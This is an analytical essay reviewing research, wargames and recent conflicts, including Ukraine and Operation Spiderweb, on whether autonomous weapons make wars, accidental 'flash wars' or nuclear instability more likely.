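RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026, addresses the question most directly. It uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country, and identifies three ways autonomous weapons might make war more likely. They could improve the attacker's chances of success, reduce the economic costs of war, or increase the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, but each would give America's competitors slightly more incentive to use force.

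The dissertation recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of winning and to lower the cost of mobilising, and give less priority to making fighting cheaper. This is meant to make US promises to defend other countries more credible, much as with B's ally above. The dissertation therefore treats robots as both a possible cause of aggression and a possible way to deter it.

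The author also tested whether robots made the Russian public more supportive of a military intervention, and found no significant effect, while moral arguments influenced support the most. The null result counts against the idea that people support a war more readily if robots do the fighting, at least in Russia. But it can't rule out a small effect, and Russian leaders depend less on public support than leaders who face competitive elections. It also doesn't apply to the mechanisms that work through the prospects of victory or the economy, which could persuade a government regardless of public opinion.

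An earlier experiment did find a large effect, though on a smaller decision, whether to deploy an aircraft in contested territory. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) describes a 2016 Center for a New American Security survey of foreign-policy experts and the general public. For each scenario, half of the respondents read about a drone and half about a crewed aircraft. According to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, almost 70% were willing to deploy a drone in contested territory, compared with 38% for a crewed aircraft. The survey also found that 71% would shoot down an intruding drone from an adversary, and 58% would shoot down a crewed aircraft.

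If we treat these percentages as the chances that two governments would act, a drone gets sent and shot down about half the time (0.70 × 0.71), and a crewed aircraft about 22% of the time (0.38 × 0.58). Surveys don't predict government decisions this neatly, but the calculation shows how two moderate changes in willingness can more than double the number of shootdowns. The number of wars wouldn't necessarily double, because losing a drone may provoke a milder response than losing a pilot.

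This result may differ from the Russian one because the two studies covered different decisions. Sending an aircraft into disputed airspace is a limited risk, and the possible death of a pilot is a large part of that risk. A military intervention raises bigger questions, such as whether the cause is just, and the choice of weapon may matter less by comparison.

Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, surveyed the public and military personnel and ran experimental wargames, in which officers played through a crisis with some conditions varied between groups. Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones lead states to launch military operations more often, chiefly because leaders don't have to fear the domestic consequences of casualties, but that the resulting confrontations are less likely to escalate. Two historical studies, of American reconnaissance during the Cold War and of Israeli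 drone use since the 1960s, also support this view by showing that governments will send drones on missions they consider too dangerous for pilots. However, many of those missions were reconnaissance flights, which are a much smaller step than an invasion.

It is harder to tell whether armed drones lead states to fight more wars, because governments that expect to fight are more likely to buy them. Azerbaijan bought Turkish and Israeli drones before its 2020 offensive in Nagorno-Karabakh, and they helped it win. But it had wanted the territory back for decades, and it lost nearly 3,000 soldiers. If drones encouraged that war, they probably did so more by improving Azerbaijan's chance of victory, as in the last row of the table, than by reducing the risk to its soldiers.

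American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen fit the casualty argument better. Gartzke treats them as early examples of one-sided automated combat, and says that technologically advanced states can begin or widen such conflicts with relatively little internal debate. The United States might have bombed some of the same targets with crewed aircraft, but it probably would not have kept pilots over remote areas for years. There is fairly good evidence that uncrewed weapons increase small uses of force, but much weaker evidence that they increase major wars.

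### The opposing case, and Ukraine

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND examined six ways AI might contribute to war. One is that AI could reduce what a state stands to lose by attacking. The others include shifts in the balance of power and preventive attacks by states that fear falling behind.

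Burdette and colleagues doubt that making aggression easier would lead to a major war. They expect machines to supplement soldiers more than replace them, and they point out that robotic forces are costly too. They also argue that leaders usually try to manage crises and that nuclear deterrence would still discourage attack. They think the net effect of AI could even be stabilizing. Burdette and colleagues are asking about major wars, while Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry about a danger between equals that begins with small wars, so the two views conflict less than they first appear to.

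The war in Ukraine since then has mostly borne out the claim that such weapons supplement soldiers. Drones carry out most strikes on both sides, yet Russia and Ukraine have each had hundreds of thousands of soldiers killed or wounded. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) uses the war to argue that armies with uncrewed weapons still need large numbers of infantry. It cites General Matthew Ridgway's warning in the 1950s against relying on air and naval power for a job that required soldiers on the ground.

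Drones have also caused many of these losses, since soldiers who move in the open near the front are easy to find and hit. An army trying to take ground suffers most. If a defender's drones raise an attacker's cost in the bargaining model from 0.2 to 0.3, the attacker's threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and more settlements are safe. A government that has watched the war in Ukraine might reasonably conclude that invading a neighbour that has many drones is a bad idea.

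We can learn less from the losses about a war between forces made up mainly of machines, because neither army has such a force. Russia's government has also kept fighting despite enormous losses, which raises doubt about how much casualties restrain leaders. Sparing its soldiers might not have made it much more aggressive. Still, it has relied mostly on well-paid volunteers since an unpopular call-up of reservists in 2022, which suggests that it sees some deaths as politically damaging. A supply of capable machines would relieve that pressure and could make a long war easier to sustain, even if it had no influence on the decision to start one.

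The claim that robotic forces are costly is only partly convincing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a price of $2 million to $5 million for the Valkyrie, an uncrewed aircraft that can accompany fighters, which is less than the price of a crewed aircraft and even some missiles. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the US military use AI to add mass, meaning large numbers of forces, which would be odd advice if such forces were unaffordable. But the purchase price is only part of the cost. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, also counts logistics, information technology and the people who operate and maintain the machines. It adds that autonomy may save the most money when no human oversees it, though with less control and safety.

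### How much is due to autonomy?

A remotely operated drone already keeps its pilot out of the aircraft. The 2016 survey and Lin-Greenberg's research compared drones with crewed aircraft, so they found effects of using uncrewed weapons. Neither shows that removing the human decision to fire makes leaders more willing to attack. Gartzke likewise considers the protection of friendly personnel the most distinctive feature of remotely piloted systems.

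Autonomy makes more difference where remote control works badly. Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so the submersible in the Taiwan example would probably have to act on its own for much of its mission. On land, jamming can cut the link, and operators of short-range drones have to work close enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them. Autonomous weapons could also reduce the number of people needed. If each hit requires three to six people, as CSIS estimates for first-person-view drones, 10,000 hits at about the same time would take 30,000 to 60,000 people. A government might have to call up reservists for that and face a public argument about it, which it might avoid with autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that fewer people in the armed forces would know about a secret campaign, so it would be easier to hide.

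How much autonomy adds to the risk depends on how reliable the remote-control link is, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose war costs A 0.20 with soldiers, 0.08 with remotely operated weapons and 0.05 with autonomous ones. A's threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.52 when it removes the soldiers, and then to 0.55 when it removes the operators. Four-fifths of the rise therefore comes from uncrewed weapons in general, and A already rejects an even split before it has any autonomous weapons. But if jamming makes remote control so unreliable that A must still send soldiers, the cost without autonomy might be 0.18 and the threshold 0.42, in which case A rejects an even split only if it has autonomous weapons.

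Autonomy could also make an attack politically harder, because most Americans in the Nigeria experiment preferred a remotely operated drone unless it was more error-prone than an autonomous one. A leader who chose autonomous weapons over remotely operated ones might therefore lose some of the support gained by keeping soldiers at home. Of these studies, only the RAND dissertation tested how robotic weapons affect support for a war itself, and it found no significant change.

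In air strikes against opponents who can't jam the signal, nearly all of the effect on leaders' willingness to start a war probably comes from having nobody on board the aircraft. Autonomy could account for most of the effect under the sea, in heavily jammed areas and in very large attacks. But no experiment has yet compared how willing leaders are to start a war when their weapons are remotely operated and when they are autonomous.

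## Can they turn a crisis into a war nobody chose?

Two governments that both want peace might still end up at war if their autonomous weapons began fighting before anyone could stop them. Writers on the subject call this a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" in which trading programs drive a market down within minutes. It differs from a war that a leader decides to start because machines make war easier to wage.

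### The flash-war argument

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which both sides believe war could break out, and each has an armed swarm close to the other's. Their argument has five steps.

1. At such close range, a swarm that waits for orders may not survive an attack. Each side therefore lets software decide, within a split second, whether to evade or to fire back.
2. One side's software detects what looks like an attack. The cause might be sunlight glinting like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other swarm, or a malfunction.
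3. The software fires.
4. The other swarm is now under real attack, and its software fires back.
5. Each reply provokes another, and the fighting spreads before any officer has worked out how it began.

Only the second step requires a mistake. From the fourth step on, both swarms correctly detect real attacks and act as their designers intended. So better recognition software would make the sequence rarer but would not stop it once it had begun.

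False alarms were fairly common in the Cold War. Altmann and Sauer mention alarms caused by sunlight reflected off clouds and by training tapes accidentally fed into an early-warning system. Each time, people held back because they could check the warning before any missiles or bombers would have arrived.

A commander who thinks mainly about losing the army's swarm could reasonably let software fire even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a crisis a real attack begins in one hour out of 10,000. The software detects 99% of real attacks, but it also raises a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000. Over 10,000 hours it will raise about ten false alarms and one real one, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. An officer with ten minutes would check each alarm, but software with half a second has to treat all eleven alike. Holding fire is the right choice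 ten times out of eleven, but the army may lose its swarm in the one real attack.

Rival militaries can't test in advance how their autonomous weapons will interact, because neither will share its software with the other. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, adds that experience won't solve this problem, since both sides keep replacing their systems and lessons from the old ones may not apply to the new. Leys also points out that if an army made its weapons perfectly predictable, a more adaptable enemy could exploit them.

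### Runaway prices

Altmann and Sauer argue that this is more than theory, because civilian programs already get into runaway interactions. In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the listings and worked out why. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The rival's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.268, enough to take a $100 book to $23.7 million in about 52 rounds.

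Neither program malfunctioned, and either rule would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price. The episode shows how two sensible rules can combine badly, but it unfolded over weeks while nobody was watching, and nobody bought the book. Commanders in a crisis would be watching closely, though they might have only seconds to react.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is closer in speed to the military case. American share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. Regulators traced the start to one fund's large automated sale of futures contracts. High-frequency trading programs then bought and resold more than 27,000 of these contracts among themselves in 14 seconds, while the price kept falling. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of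 trades made at absurd prices.

An exchange can pause trading for five seconds and cancel trades afterward, but no authority can pause two navies or undo a sinking. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge this difference, which makes the military case worse than the financial one. Other differences make it less dangerous. A trading program has permission to trade all day, while a weapon has permission to fire only when its commanders give it. A swarm also runs out of ammunition, whereas a price can rise indefinitely. And governments usually want to avoid a war, while no trader is responsible for preventing a crash.

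### Limits on automatic fire

Strikes between swarms can multiply the way the book prices did. Suppose that each side's software answers every strike with two of its own, and that each reply takes three seconds. Half a minute after a single mistaken shot, the tenth reply would consist of about 1,000 strikes, if either side had that many weapons. If people operated the drones remotely and took a minute to decide on each reply, the same sequence would take ten minutes, and they would have ten chances to stop it.

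Now suppose side B limits its software to an average of 0.4 strikes for each one it receives, while side A still answers each strike with two. Each full round multiplies the number of strikes by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the exchange dies out. One side can therefore prevent a runaway exchange without the other's agreement. But if A fires first by mistake, A will fire about five strikes in all and B only about two, and a military that fears a real attack may not accept that imbalance.

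Distance also helps by giving people time to respond. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes six minutes to cover 10 km, which is enough time for a phone call, while a missile at the speed of sound takes about half a minute. Governments could also restrict automatic fire to incoming munitions, so that software never attacks the ship or vehicle that launched them.

Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading powers to limit or rule out encounters between swarms, but they doubt that any state with such weapons would sign, because it would give up too much military capability. A 2024 wargame by CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution suggests that a more modest step may be possible. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the game's scenario, a South China Sea crisis set six years ahead, with large uncrewed fleets on both sides. The expert players concluded that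 the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused or cheated. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, said the United States probably wouldn't be giving up much, since it would likely program its craft that way anyway. This fits the example of side B, although rules for avoiding collisions restrict a navy much less than limits on returning fire.

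Limits on software don't reduce the pressure on leaders to strike first. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, expects a state facing machines capable of a sudden, powerful attack to fear that if it waits, it will have to strike back with a much weaker force. It may therefore strike first. The attack would be deliberate, even though neither side wanted it when the crisis began. A large enough remotely operated force could create the same fear, so autonomy adds to the risk mainly by making the attack faster and allowing it to involve more weapons.

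Laird also worries about how such a war would end. A government might reduce its attacks to show it is ready to talk, and software programmed to exploit every tactical opening might treat the lull as a chance to advance. CNAS (2021) warns that people could lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war if combat moves too fast for them. A ceasefire order could solve much of this problem, but only if the weapons can still receive it.

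### RAND's wargame

The best-known attempt to play out such a crisis is a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. In the game, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. Every country had AI and autonomous systems. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the game was meant to explore whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions that fast.

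The two sides used autonomy differently, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation. China left many decisions to AI, including a central advisory system called Laoshi, but had more people on its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan left most decisions to people and sent mostly machines into danger. The foundation gives this sequence of moves.

| Move | Result |
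|---|---|
| The United States launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern |
| The United States and Japan hold exercises near the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous | China watches |
| On its AI's instructions, China blockades a single Japanese port with a single destroyer | The Americans see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
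| China begins unrestricted submarine operations | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks |
| The United States and Japan send forces to hunt the submarines | China shoots down uncrewed aircraft |
| The United States and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine | The first people die |
| China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets | Damage and casualties; the fleets withdraw and China declares victory |

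The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and Wong said that the machines escalated in ways people neither expected nor could manage. But the sequence does not look much like a flash war. The Americans and Japanese decided that China's conduct had become unacceptable, then sank a submarine with people inside. In explaining the escalation, RAND emphasised that the Americans could not understand the AI's blockade, and that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed a small step. By the comparison rule, the blockade shows a danger of AI advice to commanders, and the attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft show a danger of uncrewed systems, neither of which requires a weapon that selects its own targets.

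The game's designers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but Wong recalled that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". So the danger depended on who was near the machines as well as on how the machines behaved. RAND judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, and less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting. But the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves.

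RAND's findings on deterrence are mixed. Crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a government that puts its people in danger shows that it is serious. But replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not make a country's commitment to its allies look weaker. The players also changed their weapons' level of autonomy to signal resolve. Setting a ship to fire automatically can show resolve because it leaves the captain no way to back down.

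This signal works only if the rival recognizes that the weapon is autonomous. Altmann and Sauer point out that turning on autonomy can be as simple as ticking a checkbox on a screen, and that an autonomous weapon may look identical to a remotely operated one. A rival that misses or disbelieves the signal could sail too close to a ship that will open fire. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to de-escalate.

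A single exploratory game can show that a sequence of events is conceivable and reveal possibilities its designers missed, but it can't show how likely that sequence is. Even if only 5% of such games ended in escalation, the one RAND ran could have been among them, so a single result rules out very little. RAND also described no matching game without autonomous systems, so we can't say whether the same players would have gone to war over an ordinary blockade. RAND recommends playing more scenarios.

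### What officers do when they lose a drone

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from games that did include a comparison. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each of which played the same crisis separately. In the scenario, the United States was helping an ally, Dakastan, in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia (both fictional). Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

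Four teams were told that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator, a remotely operated drone. The other three were told that it was an MC-12, a crewed plane, and that all four people aboard had died. All three of the teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes in response, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%. So even with so few teams, the result is probably not a coincidence.

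The discussions help explain this. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", and players joked about sending Katunia a bill. They still suggested diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force, mainly to discourage further attacks. But two of the teams that lost a crew would have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, which could easily have led to more fighting.

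The wargames can't separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of the crew's deaths. Lin-Greenberg's 2019 dissertation separates the two with a survey experiment in which a rival shoots down either a Global Hawk drone or a crewed U-2 spy plane over international waters. Respondents chose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. The table shows how many of the 78 military officers and 1,609 members of the American public chose a military response (a show of force or an airstrike), and how many chose the airstrike.

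| What was lost | Officers: any military response | Officers: airstrike | Public: any military response | Public: airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |
| Crewed plane, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Crewed plane, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Crewed plane, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |

Both groups were more restrained about the loss of a drone than of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so a pilot's death doesn't explain the whole difference. The officers' figures are rough because each row represents only about 20 people, but the much larger public sample shows a similar pattern. Lin-Greenberg's 2022 article reports the same result from a survey of 158 officers.

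Real cases also suggest that states respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019, after Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, President Trump said that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference". The United States replied with a cyberattack.

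People may respond less harshly to losing a drone, but another experiment in the same dissertation found that they are also more willing to shoot one down. Officers were asked how far they would go against an armed aircraft that approached a coalition base and ignored radio calls. If it was a drone, 51% would shoot it down, but only 10% would if it had a pilot. Among the public, the figures were 36% and 9%.

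We can roughly combine the two experiments by multiplying the chance of a shootdown by the chance of an airstrike in reply. With the officers' figures, an intrusion leads to an airstrike about 6% of the time for a crewed plane (0.10 × 0.57, if the pilot dies) and about 11% of the time for a drone (0.51 × 0.21). With the public's figures, the chances are nearly equal, at 2.5% for a crewed plane and 2.9% for a drone. These estimates are rough because the two scenarios differ in their details. Drones would look much safer if we used the wargames instead, in which no drone team wanted a strike. Lin-Greenberg believes that the mild responses still keep escalation under control. There is good evidence that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crew, but it does not establish that crises with drones are safer overall.

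### From remotely operated to autonomous weapons

Like a Predator, an autonomous drone has no crew aboard, so its loss should cause no more anger. To that extent, Lin-Greenberg's findings apply to autonomous weapons. They may not hold for very large losses, because Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken when repeated attacks on drones seriously reduce a state's ability to operate. A clash between swarms could do this in a minute, and a commander who had just lost most of the drones in the area might feel pressure to act before the enemy could take advantage.

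The bigger difference is that people chose the response in all of these experiments. In a flash war, software fires back before anyone can choose restraint, so the findings are little help in predicting the first minute of fighting. They are more useful for predicting what happens afterwards. Suppose two swarms destroy each other over open water and nobody dies. Each government then has to decide whether to continue. Judging by the experiments, many officers would prefer a diplomatic protest to a war, so the fighting might end there. If the swarms also hit a crewed destroyer, the three teams that lost a crew are the better guide to what would happen next.

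Lin-Greenberg's experiments also don't show how a government would respond if an autonomous weapon killed its people and the other side blamed the software. The excuse might give both governments a reason not to escalate, since nobody had ordered the attack. But the victims' government might not believe it, or might conclude that a rival with such unreliable weapons is too dangerous to leave alone. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a wargame study of a fictional US–China crisis, 107 national security experts responded after a new automated weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. That scenario is close to this one, but the study compared the experts with language models, not one kind of weapon with another.

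Researchers could settle the matter by repeating the Katunia game with a third group of teams. They would tell some teams that a Katunian officer had ordered the attack and others that an autonomous weapon had carried it out on its own, keeping the number of deaths the same. They could also let some teams choose beforehand whether their weapons may fire back automatically. That choice matters most for the flash-war argument, but none of Lin-Greenberg's teams had to make it.

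### The CSIS wargames

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, published in 2024, criticises warnings about flash wars for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames that were not designed as tests. In early 2023, CSIS ran two exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. They all received the same information, except that some knew how much AI Purple State used in its armed forces and government, while others knew only that it used some.

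In the first round, before any fighting, the two groups chose equally forceful responses on average, though the mix differed. Players who knew about Purple State's AI chose the mildest measures more often (10 times, against 4), while those who did not know about it favored moderately forceful measures that would test the rival (60% of their choices, against 36%). The groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation in later rounds. In the third round, after Purple State had attacked widely with conventional weapons, players who did not know about its AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional responses.

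CSIS takes this as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory and that uncertainty about a rival's AI can be dangerous once fighting has begun. The design supports the second conclusion more directly, because every player faced a rival with AI and the groups differed in what they knew about it. With so few players, failing to find a significant difference is also weak evidence that there is none.

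The games could not have produced a flash war. Purple State's moves were scripted to become more aggressive every round, whatever Green State did, and the players chose their responses from a menu, so software on one side never reacted to software on the other. CSIS argues, probably correctly, that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. But a flash war does not require a leader to do so, because a government could have humans make every major decision and still let a ship or a swarm defend itself automatically.

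CSIS also points out that wars are rare, so a program trained on past data should rarely predict that one is starting. This is a fair reply to fears about software that advises leaders on a rival's intentions. In the earlier example, a program that accounted properly for how rare attacks are would estimate that ten of its eleven alarms were false. Whether it fired would still depend on how its programmers weighed the loss of the swarm against the risk of starting a war.

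### Drone incidents since 2023

In recent encounters between rival states, people have shown the restraint that Lin-Greenberg describes. In 2023, Russian pilots harassed an American MQ-9 drone until it crashed into the Black Sea, and the United States did not retaliate with force. In September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. NATO fighter pilots shot some of them down, and Poland requested consultations with its allies rather than striking Russia.

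In both cases at least one side had a pilot, and governments had time to decide what to do next. Autonomous weapons from two armies are most likely to meet in Ukraine, but a clash there would be better evidence of how their software interacts than of whether such a clash can start a war, because Russia and Ukraine are already at war.

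## Could they weaken nuclear deterrence?

Autonomous weapons could endanger peace between nuclear powers without ever being fired, if they gave one side a way to find and destroy the missiles, submarines and bombers the other would need to retaliate.

Deterrence rests largely on second-strike capability, because a nuclear attack gains nothing if the victim can still retaliate. If a country keeps 50 nuclear missiles on trucks, and a rival's drones have a 90% chance of destroying each truck before it can launch, five trucks survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the rival would be reckless to attack. If the drones have a 99% chance against each truck, the chance that none survives jumps to about 60%. The drones would need a 99.8% success rate against each truck to have a 90% chance of destroying all 50.

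These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently, whereas drones with shared software are likelier to succeed or fail together.

A country that carries its nuclear missiles on trucks doesn't know how many of them a rival's drones could destroy, so it has to plan for heavy losses. It might scatter its missiles at the first sign of trouble, prepare to launch on warning, or let local commanders fire without further orders. All of these make nuclear war by mistake more likely, even if the rival bought its drones to hunt ordinary artillery and never meant to use them against missiles. A government can also use conventionally armed drones without starting a nuclear war itself, and once fighting has begun, the other side can't easily tell whether drones over its missile fields are looking for tanks or for its nuclear missiles.

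### Finding mobile launchers

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how drones might watch mobile launchers while algorithms combine reports from many sensors to track the launchers almost in real time. Horowitz's main objection is that an attacker who has located a launcher must still send its position to a weapon, and the weapon must then travel there. The table shows how far a launcher could drive in that time at 40 km/h, and the area it could then be in.

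| Time from detection to strike | Distance driven | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² |
| 30 seconds | 0.3 km | 0.35 km² |

Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the search area is smaller, but delay has a similar effect. An armed drone that finds the launcher and attacks it directly removes most of the delay. A remotely operated drone could do this too, as long as its radio link worked deep inside enemy territory despite enemy jamming. Autonomy could therefore make a difference by letting the drone attack without that link.

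However, the attacker has to destroy all the launchers at about the same time, or the surviving ones will fire. If the launchers could be anywhere in 100,000 km² and each drone can watch 50 km², the attacker needs 2,000 drones in the air at once, plus replacements as they run out of fuel, and the defender will notice them. Horowitz thinks an attacker would probably hesitate because so much could go wrong, especially against an enemy that is trying to hide its launchers. A surprise attack in peacetime is the exception. The objection also seems weaker when the target is a small country with few launchers and poor air defences, such as North Korea.

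### Tracking submarines

Some submarines that carry nuclear missiles must pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. One such passage is the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, where sensors on the seabed could report a submarine as it left. Software could also pick out faint signals and suggest where to search. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean aimed to collect ocean data and train algorithms to track submarines better than people can.

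Horowitz doubts that underwater drones and sensors will find and track nuclear-armed submarines well enough to endanger them. A drone would have to follow a submarine quietly for weeks with little room for batteries. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a drone that doubles its speed drains its battery about eight times as fast and covers only about a quarter of the distance. A nuclear-powered submarine can speed up without running low on fuel, although it becomes noisier.

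A drone tracking a submarine would also have difficulty communicating. Radio hardly penetrates seawater. Sound carries little data and may reveal the drone, and a drone that surfaces to transmit may lose the submarine.

The number of sensors needed is another obstacle. Suppose each sensor can hear a quiet submarine 1 km away and the attacker has to cover a 1,000 km gap. A single row would take 500 sensors, and a submarine moving at 10 km/h would be within range of that row for at most 12 minutes. After an hour it could be 10 km away in any of several directions, so the attacker would need many more rows or a drone that can follow it. Horowitz believes that even monitoring British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

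Horowitz concedes that the risk would grow if AI and these other technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. AI has improved very quickly, but better software doesn't remove the need to recharge batteries, so the objections about power and communication still apply.

Much of the risk to submarines comes from better surveillance, because a sensor network that guided a crewed aircraft to a submarine would threaten it without any autonomous weapon. An armed drone that could attack without reporting back would add to the risk, mainly because it would avoid the communication problem.

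### Ukraine's attack on Russia's bomber bases

Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, is the best real example of cheap drones striking nuclear forces. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Ukraine's security service smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers, who apparently knew nothing of the plan, parked the trucks near the target bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off. Those drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, or at most about $117,000, though the operation also took 18 months to prepare.

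Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five targeted bases, but the attack on one, Ukrainka, failed because munitions exploded on the way. Estimates of the damage vary widely. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, Ukrainian government sources reported 41 aircraft hit and at least 13 destroyed. A preliminary count in CEPA's *Ukraine attack the spiders web still needs humans* records at least seven Tu-95 and four Tu-22M3 bombers and one transport plane as destroyed, and two A-50 radar planes as damaged.

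Of these aircraft, only the Tu-95s counted as strategic nuclear bombers under New START. Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* cites an estimate of 52 Tu-95s in service the month before, so Russia lost about 13% of them. The article found no evidence that Ukraine destroyed any Tu-160s, the other bomber the treaty counted.

The drones were partly automated. Open-source autopilot software kept them stable and could fly them to set points, while operators in Ukraine watched through their cameras over Russia's mobile network. Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, finds no evidence for claims that they were fully autonomous. In the longer videos, the drones fly at about 10 metres per second, although the airframe can reach 40, and one lands gently on a bomber's wing. Weaver would expect this from a person steering over a slow connection. Ukraine's security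 service, quoted by National Security Journal, did say it combined AI algorithms with "manual operator intervention". The software may have helped to aim at weak points such as fuel tanks, but CEPA knows of no direct evidence for this.

#### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

Russia responded to the Spiderweb attack with record drone and missile attacks on Ukraine, according to *Why U.S. should be worried about Ukrainian attack on Russian warplanes* (Harvard Gazette, 2025), but all of them were conventional. Its 2024 doctrine gave it some grounds for using nuclear weapons. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions under which Russia might do so, including an attack on critical infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". Another condition is a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross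 the Russian border, but the Spiderweb drones took off inside Russia.

The attack did little to reduce Russia's ability to retaliate. In March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia had about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, with 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and about 200 at bomber bases. Destroying every bomber would leave the other 89% of these warheads. In *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, Starchak (2025) adds that Russia has in practice turned its strategic bombers into conventional weapons, using them to launch cruise missiles at Syria and then Ukraine. The bombers were an obvious military target for Ukraine whether or not they could carry nuclear weapons.

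Starchak concludes that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response within a local conventional conflict. This goes too far, because even if the chance of a nuclear response had been 20%, Russia would still have held back four times out of five. Other attacks on Russian nuclear forces make the evidence a little stronger. Ukrainian drones damaged bombers at the Engels base in 2022, and in May 2024 Ukraine launched drones at radars that watch for incoming nuclear missiles. But all of these attacks involved the same two governments, and Ukraine may have limited its choice of targets. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, said in Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that the United States had probably hinted after the radar attack that Ukraine should be careful with certain targets.

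Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so the Kremlin didn't have to fear that the drones were the first wave of a nuclear attack. If American drones had destroyed the same bombers during a crisis, Russia might have concluded that its silos and submarines were next, and felt pressure to use them before it lost them. The absence of nuclear escalation in 2025 is good evidence that a nuclear power can lose some of its bombers without using nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to an attack by a nuclear rival, or one that threatens most of its arsenal.

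Attacks on radars and command posts may be more dangerous than attacks on bombers. A country that loses a few bombers still knows how many it has left, but without its early-warning radars it can't see whether missiles are coming. Horowitz notes that some countries use the same command systems for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to slow an army could also disrupt nuclear orders.

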